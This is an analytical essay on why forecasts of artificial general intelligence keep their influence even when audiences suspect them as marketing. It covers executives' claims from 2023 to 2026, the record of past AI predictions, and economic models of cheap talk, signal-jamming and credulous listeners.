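# Why AGI timeline hype persists even when audiences suspect it is a marketing tactic

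## What AGI timeline claims are and why their influence is puzzling

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. An AGI timeline is a prediction of when such AI will arrive, given as a date, a range of years or a probability by some date. For years, the heads of AI companies have offered timelines, many of them short, and in 2026 some industry leaders declared that AGI was already here. Critics say these statements help sell shares, subscriptions and chips, and many listeners suspect the same. Yet investors still fund the companies, engineers join them, and governments plan around the forecasts. This continued influence is puzzling because one would expect a sales pitch to become less persuasive once the audience recognises it as one.

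### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It distinguished general systems from expert systems, programs that applied fixed rules within one narrow field. For a long time it appeared only in technical papers, and its meaning has shifted since it spread beyond them, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

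OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes that wording alongside the company's newest claims. Read literally, the definition covers bricklaying and nursing as well as desk work, and it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to kinds of job, hours or wages. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) recounts that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a quite different test, defining AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

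The two tests can give different results. A system might outperform people at most jobs but earn little because rivals with similar systems push the price down to cost. Another might earn $100 billion from a huge number of cheap subscriptions while outperforming almost nobody at a whole job. Some executives decline to define the term. Hanna and Bender note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no one-sentence definition.

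Because definitions of AGI vary, two executives who both say "by 2030" may be predicting different things. A speaker who gives a date without defining AGI can later declare success or ask for more time, whichever is convenient.

### Claims from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious in March 2025, giving five to ten years for AI that matches people at any task. The AI Now Institute cites both forecasts. On 5 January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog: "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Critics still quote this statement. Altman gave no date, but Fortune (2025) treated it as a claim that AGI was imminent.

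On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a large investment in AI infrastructure. At the press conference, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said that "AGI is coming very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would follow and open a golden age. Altman was on stage with him. Son's remark is a clear example of a timeline that works as a pitch, whatever else it may be, because he made it at the launch of a project to fund the technology he was forecasting.

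The September 2026 statements went further, because they described AGI as already here. On 3 September OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to judge whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He told Fortune (2026) that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces.

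Reporters also asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the old agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, and saw no downside for OpenAI in using it as one. He has a point about the downside, since OpenAI could not use the word lightly while it had contractual force and now can.

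Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, replied to the release on X. He wrote "AGI has arrived" and said that more than 100,000 Nvidia processors were behind Astra and 400,000 more were coming online next. Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) carries the full post. It was his second such announcement of the year. In March he had pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August, on a call with investors, he had called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. Daniel Sims collected these statements in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

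Yet days before the release, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's summary of a Guardian report. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by a language model, places the remark on a podcast and adds that he called AGI "a very poorly defined term". This second quotation deserves more caution than the first. Some critics have since attributed the announcement of the "age of AGI" to Altman as well. *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026) attributes it to both Huang and Altman, but the reporters who covered the briefing heard it from Brockman.

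Altman's other statements make it doubtful that his phrase was a confession. By August 2025, Fortune reported, he was already calling the term unhelpful. Yet in July 2026 he told a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese-language account by 龙. He could consider the term useless and still expect AGI to arrive. But his remark does show that the suspicion is no secret, since the head of the company that made AGI its mission has publicly called it a marketing term.

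### The marketing charge and the reply to it

Critics who call AGI talk marketing make several different accusations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, answered Huang within hours, objecting that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the exchange. Marcus is criticizing the method, since a company with an interest in the answer announced it without doing the work that would let anyone check it.

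Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, object to the concept of AGI itself. They say the term refers to no particular imminent technology, and that people tend to define it in ways that suit their own finances. They argue that this vagueness helps executives collect private capital and public money while avoiding accountability. They say it also lends credibility to existing products, because a politician who sees a chatbot as a step towards AGI can imagine that it will fix traffic or homelessness. According to Bender and Hanna, promises of AGI also helped motivate both Stargate and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

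Researchers at the AI Now Institute make an economic version of the argument. They argue that companies always present AGI as approaching because the prospect sustains investment in computing power, and that this spending protects the few firms already able to afford it. They make the same criticism of people who warn that AGI could destroy humanity, since such warnings also advertise the product as immensely powerful. The journalist Brian Merchant did much of the groundwork for the institute. His *AI Generated Business* (2024) traces how OpenAI moved from talk of safe AI to a business built on expectation, and describes how the idea of AGI helps the company attract investment and corporate customers, recruit staff, and gain influence.

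Merchant and the AI Now researchers describe effects that AGI talk would have even if the speakers believed what they were saying. Sims's remark that Huang sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips is about motive. Writers who call AGI claims marketing often go from describing effects to alleging motives, though the evidence for the effects is much stronger.

Defenders of the people making AGI timeline claims reply that the speakers mean what they say. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said he founded the company because he believed, and still believed, that building AGI and making it a force for good would be among the most positive things anyone could do. OpenAI's founders were writing about human-level AI in December 2015, when the company had, in Merchant's account, no discernible business model, although he adds that they had profit in mind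 from the start. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" An interview is weak evidence, since a believer and a salesman would give the same answer. The chants are slightly better evidence because their audience was internal, though a leader might also use them to keep staff motivated. Private documents and decisions that required sacrifice would be stronger evidence.

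### Truth, sincerity and profit

People arguing about AGI hype often conflate three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker gains if others believe it. Each requires different evidence. Judging whether AGI is near requires looking at what AI systems can do. What speakers say privately and how they use their own money and time indicate whether they believe the claim, while shareholdings and sales figures indicate whether they profit when others believe it.

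A surgeon who recommends an operation earns a fee for performing it, but she may also believe the patient needs it, and she may be right. A claim about AGI can likewise be profitable, sincere and true, and showing that it is one of these does not settle whether it is the others. Forrester, for example, concluded that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement because he defined nothing. Yet the headline of the same analysis agrees with him, and Forrester also criticizes Marcus for moving the goalposts, arguing that several of the ten requirements he named in a bet look more like superintelligence than AGI.

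Hype is a claim stronger than the evidence available at the time. It may be sincere, and it may later turn out to be correct by luck or instinct.

Profit does matter in one way. It affects how much a listener should learn from the bare fact that the speaker made the claim. Suppose a listener puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20 per cent, and then an executive announces that it will come within five years. Write *a* for the probability that he would announce this if it were true and *b* for the probability that he would announce it if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new estimate:

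0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

If the executive is fairly careful, with *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.3, the estimate rises to about 43 per cent. If he would make the claim regardless, with both at 0.9, it stays at 20 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Believing a claim less because the speaker gains from it is called discounting, and a full discount returns the listener to her original estimate, not to zero. A person who concludes that AGI must be far away because Huang sells chips is also mistaken, since he would sell them whether AGI was near or far.

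### Investors, employees and the public

The people who hear these claims differ in what they can do about them, and in what a mistake costs them.

An investor can buy, hold, sell or stay out. If the company's shares trade on an exchange, she can also bet against it by selling borrowed shares. Having money at stake gives her a strong reason to see through exaggeration, but her return depends on what other investors will pay later as well as on whether AGI arrives. An employee decides whether to join, how much of his pay to take in shares, and when to leave. He can see more of the technology than an outsider, and he commits years of his career. Members of the public mostly encounter the claims as news. They can pay for a chatbot, change what they study, vote, or oppose a data centre in their town. Many will do nothing, and a wrong belief about AGI does them little harm, so they have little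 reason to check the claims.

Some speakers are also part of the audience for these claims. Son invests in AI companies, and Huang has to decide how many chips to make based on his customers' forecasts. A claim that persuades one audience can also influence another indirectly. For example, investors who believe it may fund a company, which impresses job applicants, and hiring someone famous impresses investors in turn.

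Audiences can easily find the accusation that AGI timeline claims are marketing. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported Huang's statement as straight news in Fox Business. The next day, TechSpot published the accusation that he was trying to sell chips, and TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* makes much the same complaint. Readers now encounter the claim and the suspicion almost together, so ignorance of the motive cannot fully explain why such claims remain influential.

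### Four candidate answers

The simplest answer is that people know the speaker profits from the claim but discount it too little. The listener in the example should return to 20 per cent but ends up at 30. She may have heard the forecast so often that it feels familiar, or she may remember it after forgetting who made it. If this is right, beliefs should drift towards the claims even among people who say they distrust the source, and better warnings should reduce that drift.

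Warnings about AGI timeline claims would do nothing if people act on the claims without believing them. An investor may think a company is overpriced but buy shares anyway, hoping to sell before the price falls. An engineer may doubt that AGI is near but take an AI job for the salary and the interesting work. A manager may pay for AI tools because her competitors have them, and because being wrong alone would be worse for her than making the same mistake as everyone else. None of these people is fooled, and their own beliefs about AGI matter less than what they expect others to do. Surveys of belief would therefore miss most of what keeps the claims effective.

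Claims may also change the world they describe. Sociologists call such claims performative expectations. Son's forecast came with a plan to build data centres, which make more capable AI more likely. Training large models takes more money than anyone would supply without some belief in the result, so a forecast that attracts the money becomes more likely to come true. This complicates the accusation of exaggeration, because a claim can go beyond the evidence when someone makes it but match the evidence later, partly because they made it. However, funding cannot make a forecast come true if the method cannot work.

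The last explanation is that the claims are partly right, which the marketing charge leaves out. In 2025 the AI Now Institute complained that companies based their case for AGI on tests of narrow skills, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and completed 72.6 per cent of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work. Those scores do not answer the institute's objection, since answering closed questions is still a small part of most jobs, and they do not show that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. But they do show that listeners had evidence beyond the speakers' word. Someone who distrusted Altman in January 2025 but still took his forecast seriously because the systems kept improving was not being gullible. To the extent that this describes the audience, telling people to be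 more suspicious would leave them worse informed.

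## How past forecasts of human-level AI have fared

Scientists have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and for most of that time they had no products to sell. The dates they gave passed without human-level AI arriving. Critics cite this record to dismiss today's timelines, but they often misstate it. Several forecasts made since 2023 have also done much better than the old ones.

### The early misses

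In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow founder of AI research. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, reprints the lecture's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements". Simon added, with no date except "a visible future", that machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

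Simon predicted in a lecture that a computer would win the chess title by 1967. No program was close by then, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. In a 1998 email exchange about the lecture (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, adding, "Some people never seem to learn."

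The early researchers also misjudged what a win at chess would mean. Many believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, according to a history quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. But Deep Blue could only play chess. Forecasters can therefore misjudge what a milestone implies as well as when it will arrive.

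Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and quotes the sentences around it. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. He was forecasting what machines could do, and he expected people to keep working in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. The forecast still failed, because in 1980 (or 1985, on the later dating) machines could do only a small part of the work people did.

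The other forecast that critics often cite comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The journalist, Brad Darrach, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". No such machine existed by 1978. But Minsky denied the quotation when it was published, wrote a long rebuttal, and was still calling it "made up" in the 1990s. Darrach's other reporting gives some reason to believe Minsky. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Still, Minsky was certainly an optimist. In 1967 he had written that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

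Some forecasters postponed their dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed the date back 16 years, guessing that a machine smarter than any person would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years.

Both funders and researchers reacted to these failures. A critical report in 1966 led the US government to cancel its funding for machine translation, and after another in 1973 Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned within a few years, but mostly for expert systems with narrow commercial uses. By Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term, and older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming. Today's persistent timeline talk therefore differs from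 the period after the missed forecasts of the 1960s, when progress towards general intelligence seemed to stall and researchers stopped giving dates.

### Counting the forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 published predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s. They found 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI and reduced each to a single date. The most common forecast put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of who made it or when. The data did not support the popular joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and just like past forecasts that had already failed.

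Both halves of that conclusion now look doubtful. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how someone had reached a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala took the entry "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert. As a result, some forecasters, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

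Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, admitted the mistake but held that experts were still poor at forecasting human-level AI, because they disagreed so widely and had so often been wrong. Armstrong then redid the count with better groups. People working on AGI put 54 per cent of their forecasts 10 to 25 years out, compared with 47 per cent for futurists and 27 per cent for other AI researchers. The people working on AGI may have known something the others didn't, but it's at least as likely that optimists choose to work on it, and there is too little data to tell which.

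The comparison with failed forecasts has a subtler flaw. Suppose that in 1990 equal numbers of people predicted human-level AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2010 the ten-year and twenty-year forecasts have failed, but the thirty-year ones could still come true. A collection of known failures will therefore always contain too many short forecasts. If it still resembles the full collection, recent forecasters must have been giving shorter timelines than earlier ones did. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this objection, then compares forecasts directly by the date they were made. Those made before and after 2000 are much alike, which counts against the forecasters, though less than it seems to. Someone who gives AI a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and never learns anything new, can consistently say every year until it arrives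 that it is more likely than not within about 23 years.

People who forecast AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The gap is an old one. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 per cent thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away, but their forecasts are now little remembered. Someone who learns about AI from headlines therefore hears mostly from optimists, even if all of them are honest.

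### Claims made from 2023 to 2025

Since 2023, forecasts have typically placed human-level AI a few years away rather than a couple of decades, so people can now check many claims soon after hearing them.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation could arrive "in two or three years", but it might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

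In *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, Marcus complained in March 2025 that Amodei had quietly moved his date back to 2026 or 2027 and that interviewers had let him. But Marcus quoted Amodei's 2023 forecast without the qualification that followed it, and the later date is for a much stronger claim, AI that matches Nobel Prize winners, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Marcus's criticism of vagueness is better supported, because Amodei said in the same 2023 interview that he suspected all the thresholds would fall "within a few years", which sets no definite deadline.

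Elon Musk was less careful, and gave two deadlines for AI smarter than humans in one April 2024 interview. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as saying "probably around the end of next year". A Reuters report in the Otago Daily Times, *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*, gives the forecast as "probably next year, within two years". Both deadlines have passed. In January 2025, Sam Altman said that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term about to begin (VentureBeat, 2025).

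*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed of the forecasts. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues describe a scenario that runs from 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. They included many numbers so that people could check the forecast, and later graded its 2025 predictions themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

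In January 2025 Marcus, a sceptic, stood by his prediction that AGI would not arrive that year. In March he called Amodei's new forecast, that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, "fanciful".

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | August 2023 | AI "like a generally well educated human" in an hour's talk "could happen in two or three years" | August 2026 | Met |
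| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and make a real difference to what companies produce | End of 2025 | Half met: agents came, but the effect on output was small |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AGI "during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Marcus | January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
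| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Met at Anthropic, by his account; not shown for the industry |
| Marcus | March 2025 | That forecast is "fanciful", and people will still have to debug and maintain code | September 2025 | Half right: wrong about Anthropic, right about the need for people |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence, after a detailed path through 2025 and 2026 | End of 2027 | Open; measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace |

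Several of these verdicts rest on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, a second conversation between Patel and Amodei in early 2026. Patel told Amodei that his 2023 forecast had been right, but Amodei said, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." Because Amodei has a strong commercial incentive to claim more, this is good evidence against Musk and in favour of Marcus. Amodei also guessed that coding models had sped up work by perhaps 5 per cent in mid-2025 and by 15 to 20 per cent half a year later. If the gain in 2025 was that small at a company that makes the tools, agents are unlikely to have transformed many other companies.

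The grading of *AI 2027* is debatable. Its authors graded their own work, which may have made them lenient, although their figure of 65 per cent is not flattering. *Checking in on AI-2027* is more favourable and finds that the developments the scenario predicted for August 2025 came in September. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

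The claims that did well describe something a person could observe, such as an hour's conversation or a share of lines of code. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one person but named no task that would show it, and his prediction failed. Even checkable forecasts by people who follow the field closely are often wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the year ahead, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025.

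### The retreat of 2025 and what came after it

The boldest claims yet about AGI came in early 2025, but by the end of the year many forecasters had pushed back their dates for it. Altman was the first to soften his tone. Two weeks after he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, rumours spread that the company already had it, and Fortune reported that he was asking fans to lower their expectations. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, many users who had hoped for a leap as large as the one to GPT-4 found a more modest improvement, and some asked for the older model back. That same month, Altman called AGI an unhelpful term.

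In October the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, gave Patel much longer timelines. Asked what was holding back coding agents, he answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had contributed to *AI 2027*, took this as support for its own prediction that AI able to outdo the best human programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the scenario's other forecasters thought. Over the year three of the scenario's authors drifted towards that position. FutureSearch reported that two of them then "snapped back" to earlier dates in the first months of 2026. By then FutureSearch itself was describing many of the scenario's details as "scarily close" to reality.

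People who move their dates later when progress disappoints and earlier when it picks up are responding to something besides the need to sell, so their forecasts are more informative than a fixed sales pitch. But two reversals in about a year suggest that they give too much weight to the latest few months.

Model capabilities by early 2026 gave the shorter forecasts some support. In his second Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei recalled that scores on the original OSWorld test had climbed from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in 15 months. He also said that some engineers at Anthropic now wrote no code themselves. He put the chance of his "country of geniuses" arriving within ten years at 90 per cent, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three. Amodei sells these tools, but others had seen the same trend. *Checking in on AI-2027* reported that an agent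 built on GPT-5 had already passed a score that *AI 2027* projected for computer use. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect result on the hardest FrontierMath problems.

None of this proves that AGI has arrived. Amodei was less sure about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But the people who concluded from GPT-5 that progress had stalled turned out to be wrong within a year.

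### Why missed deadlines cost so little

Vaguer claims are harder to prove wrong, and listeners often add the strongest part themselves. Patel, for example, granted that Amodei's 2023 forecast had come true but still felt "unsatisfied", because he had assumed that a machine able to talk like an educated person could also do large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him at the time that it might not. Much of the hype in this case came from Patel's own inference, so scoring Amodei's words would not reveal it.

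The favourite horizon, "a few years", also helps. It is close enough to excite people and, as Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* points out, far enough away that most of them will have forgotten the promise when it falls due, so the speaker can make it again. Marcus similarly complained that Amodei's interviewers never brought up his earlier forecast. Patel, however, did return to his 2023 question on air with the man who had answered it.

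Vague forecasts and forgetful audiences also existed in the 1970s, but they did not save the forecasters then. Now, AI has improved by the time each predicted date passes. Musk's deadline passed without an AI smarter than any human, but by then coding agents could do work that no model could do when he made the prediction. To most people that feels like a forecast running late, and it takes effort to remember that he had promised something other than better coding agents.

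### "When Prophecy Fails"

Writers who find AI timelines cultish often offer a different explanation, that each missed AGI date makes believers more devoted. They draw the analogy from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. When neither came, they wrote, her followers believed more firmly than before and began to seek converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people who have staked a lot on a belief will defend it against the facts to escape the discomfort of having been wrong.

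The original story is probably false. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) found from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date and gave up its belief soon after it. Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered heavily. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and prodded Martin into writing the message that explained why the flood hadn't come. The book then cited that message as evidence that the group's faith had persisted.

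Later studies of other groups did not support the book either. According to Kelly, failed predictions did not lead a group of Pentecostals to seek converts, and they caused a Baha'i group to shrink and Jehovah's Witnesses to preach less. Reviews that found religious groups surviving such failures drew largely on groups that still existed to be studied.

Kelly is a severe critic, and The Debrief's press report on his work, *Alarm Bells Went Off*, treats his work as raising serious questions. The blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a passage from The Debrief saying that not everyone thinks his arguments overturn the older view. Dissonance theory also has decades of laboratory research behind it, which the archive does not address. But if prophets usually lose followers when their prophecies fail, the survival of AI timelines needs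 another explanation. The obvious difference is that some of the predicted AI progress has happened, while no part of the predicted flood did.

### What a track record can show

Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have been wrong, however skilled the forecasters. The failure of all expired forecasts is therefore very little evidence about the next one. Forecasts of intermediate milestones, and how late those milestones were reached, are more informative.

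By that measure, forecasters have improved. Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took forty, four times as long. Progress was running at 65 per cent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so it was taking about one and a half times as long as forecast. The comparison is rough because it sets one chess match against an average of many benchmarks over a single year, and short-range forecasts are easier to make. It also doesn't show whether the last steps to AGI will take as long as anyone expects.

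A record like this can justify pushing a speaker's dates back, but not ignoring him. Betting against every dated claim of human-level AI would have won money from 1967 to at least the end of 2025. The same scepticism led Axios, in early 2025, to describe the industry as forever promising breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". Months later, by Amodei's account, AI was writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic. A student choosing a degree in 2023 would have been badly misled by Musk's date a year later, but at least as badly by assuming that, because such dates are usually wrong, the work she was training for would look the same when she graduated.

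## Economic models of exaggeration that the audience expects

A listener who knows the record of past forecasts will add a few years to an executive's predicted AGI date. The executive can foresee this, so it isn't obvious why the executive still exaggerates or why anyone listens. Economists have studied this puzzle since the 1980s, mostly among company managers, stock analysts and job applicants. They use models to explain how exaggeration can persist even when everyone sees through it, and under what conditions it does deceive people.

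### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such statements can be informative even when the speaker has something to sell. In their model, a speaker knows something the listener doesn't and wants her to believe something a little different from the truth. She cannot trust a precise statement from him, but she can learn something from a vague one, and she learns more the closer their interests are.

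As an invented example, suppose an executive knows how many years remain until AGI, while his listeners think every value from 0 to 20 equally likely. He wants them to expect it two years too early, but not much earlier than that, because investors would then demand their returns before he can deliver. If he names an exact year and listeners add two years to correct him, he can name a year two years earlier still, and so on without end. His words can still carry information because, as *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains, a statement can be meaningful without having a precise meaning.

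Suppose now that he says only "soon" or "not soon". Listeners take "soon" to mean anything up to 14 years, or 7 on average, and "not soon" to mean 14 to 20 years, or 17 on average. An executive who knows that AGI is 16 years away would like them to believe 14. Saying "not soon" would make them believe 17, three years later than he wants, while "soon" would make them believe 7, seven years earlier than he wants. He therefore tells the truth, because the only lie available would exaggerate too much. Listeners who would have guessed 10 years now guess 7 or 17, and their typical error falls from 5.8 years to about 3.5. But if he wanted them to be wrong by five years or more, they would learn nothing even from these two answers.

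In an example from Farrell and Rabin, a job applicant wants the demanding, better-paid position whether or not she has the ability for it, so an employer learns nothing when she says that her ability is high. Audiences likewise learn nothing from the forecast of an executive who wants people to expect AGI sooner, whatever the truth. Some AI executives are closer to this position than others. A company selling chips this year gains from predictions that AGI will arrive soon, almost regardless of what happens later, while a company that must return to the same investors every year has some reason not to raise their hopes too high.

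In theory, listeners can always ignore cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language do this. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also say that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. If so, real listeners may respond more strongly to a self-interested claim than listeners in these models do.

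### Why no speaker can afford to stop

Exaggeration and the audience's correction for it stop escalating once exaggeration has a downside for the speaker. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, studied managers who raise this year's profits at the expense of later ones, for example by spending less on client service. Shareholders cannot see these choices, but they know that managers make them, so they discount reported profits by the right amount. The managers continue even though they fool nobody. Economists call this signal-jamming, meaning exaggeration that everyone expects and corrects for but that no speaker can stop without losing out.

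The same reasoning applies to timelines. Suppose an executive gains 4 units for each year sooner that investors expect AGI, but loses *a*² units in reputation, awkward questions and a bad conscience when he exaggerates by *a* years. The penalty grows faster than the exaggeration. His net gain is 4*a* − *a*², which comes to 3 units for one year of exaggeration, 4 for two years and 3 for three. His best choice is two years, where the slope of the net gain, 4 − 2*a*, equals zero.

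Investors can do this calculation too. If he expects AGI in ten years, he will say eight, and they will add two and arrive at ten. The exaggeration loses him 4 units and persuades nobody. But if he says ten, they will still add two and conclude that he expects AGI in twelve years, which loses him 8 units instead of 4. The table compares his result in each case with what he would get if he were candid and believed.

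| | Investors take his date literally | Investors add two years |
|---|---|---|
| He is candid | 0 | −8 |
| He exaggerates by two years | +4 | −4 |

He does 4 units better by exaggerating, whatever investors assume. He would prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one, but he can't get there alone, because if investors took his dates literally, he would have a reason to start exaggerating again. Stein compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible individual choices lead to a result the players would rather avoid. Stein calls it a fallacy to argue that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying".

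In Stein's model, a manager is under more pressure to inflate current profits when he needs a high share price now, perhaps because he must soon issue new shares, and when investors infer more from those profits. Stein expected the problem to be mild at start-ups, because investors can learn little about their future from their profits. A fund manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked that they didn't worry about current earnings "until they turn positive". A company whose value depends on AGI is in much the same position, because its investors have to judge it by something other than profits. If they use its forecasts, the company will be under pressure to inflate them.

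In Stein's model, managers know no more than the market about what their firm is worth, so investors learn nothing new from the inflated profits. The executive in the timeline example does have a private estimate, which investors recover by adding two years to the stated date. An exaggerated date can therefore be as informative as an honest one to a listener who knows the size of the exaggeration.

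This model explains why AGI hype continues after the audience recognises it as marketing. Accusing the speaker of marketing changes nothing, because investors already discount his claims and he would lose by becoming candid. But the model does not explain why the hype influences anyone, since investors in the example end up believing exactly what they would have believed if everyone had been honest.

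However, candour does not always make a company look weak. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, modelled firms whose share price has fallen. Firms in temporary trouble cut investment to raise their profits and look strong, but those with strong fundamentals don't need to. By analogy, an AI company whose product is visibly in demand can give a modest timeline without looking weak. That may be one reason Amodei could say in early 2026 that he didn't believe AGI had basically arrived.

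### Credulous listeners

Exaggeration shifts beliefs once some listeners take it at face value. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models an audience in which some people believe the claim and others correct for the exaggeration, with stock analysts and their clients as the main example. Suppose 30 per cent of the executive's audience believe his forecast of eight years, while the other 70 per cent add two and believe ten. The average belief is then 9.4 years, 0.6 years too early.

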